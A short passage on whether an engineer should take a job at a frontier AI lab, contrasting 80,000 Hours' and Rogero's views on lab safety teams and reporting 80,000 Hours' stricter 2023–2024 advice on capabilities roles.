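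The main disagreement is about safety teams inside the labs. 80,000 Hours thinks people on these teams can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it, partly because they have access to stronger models and more compute. Rogero thinks most of the teams' work serves further scaling. The engineer can't tell from a job title whether a safety role would reduce risk.

80,000 Hours has also become stricter about capabilities work. Its 2023 review called such work probably harmful overall, but said many junior roles wouldn't be harmful and the skills gained early in a career usually mattered more than the work's direct effects. In 2024 it recommended avoiding most jobs at frontier companies unless the applicant felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

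In the 2024 review, 80,000 Hours also warns that it has heard of companies encouraging people who apply to a lab's safety team to try for other roles during the hiring process. If that happens to the engineer, she should judge the new role on its own effects, even if the company, salary and colleagues are the same.
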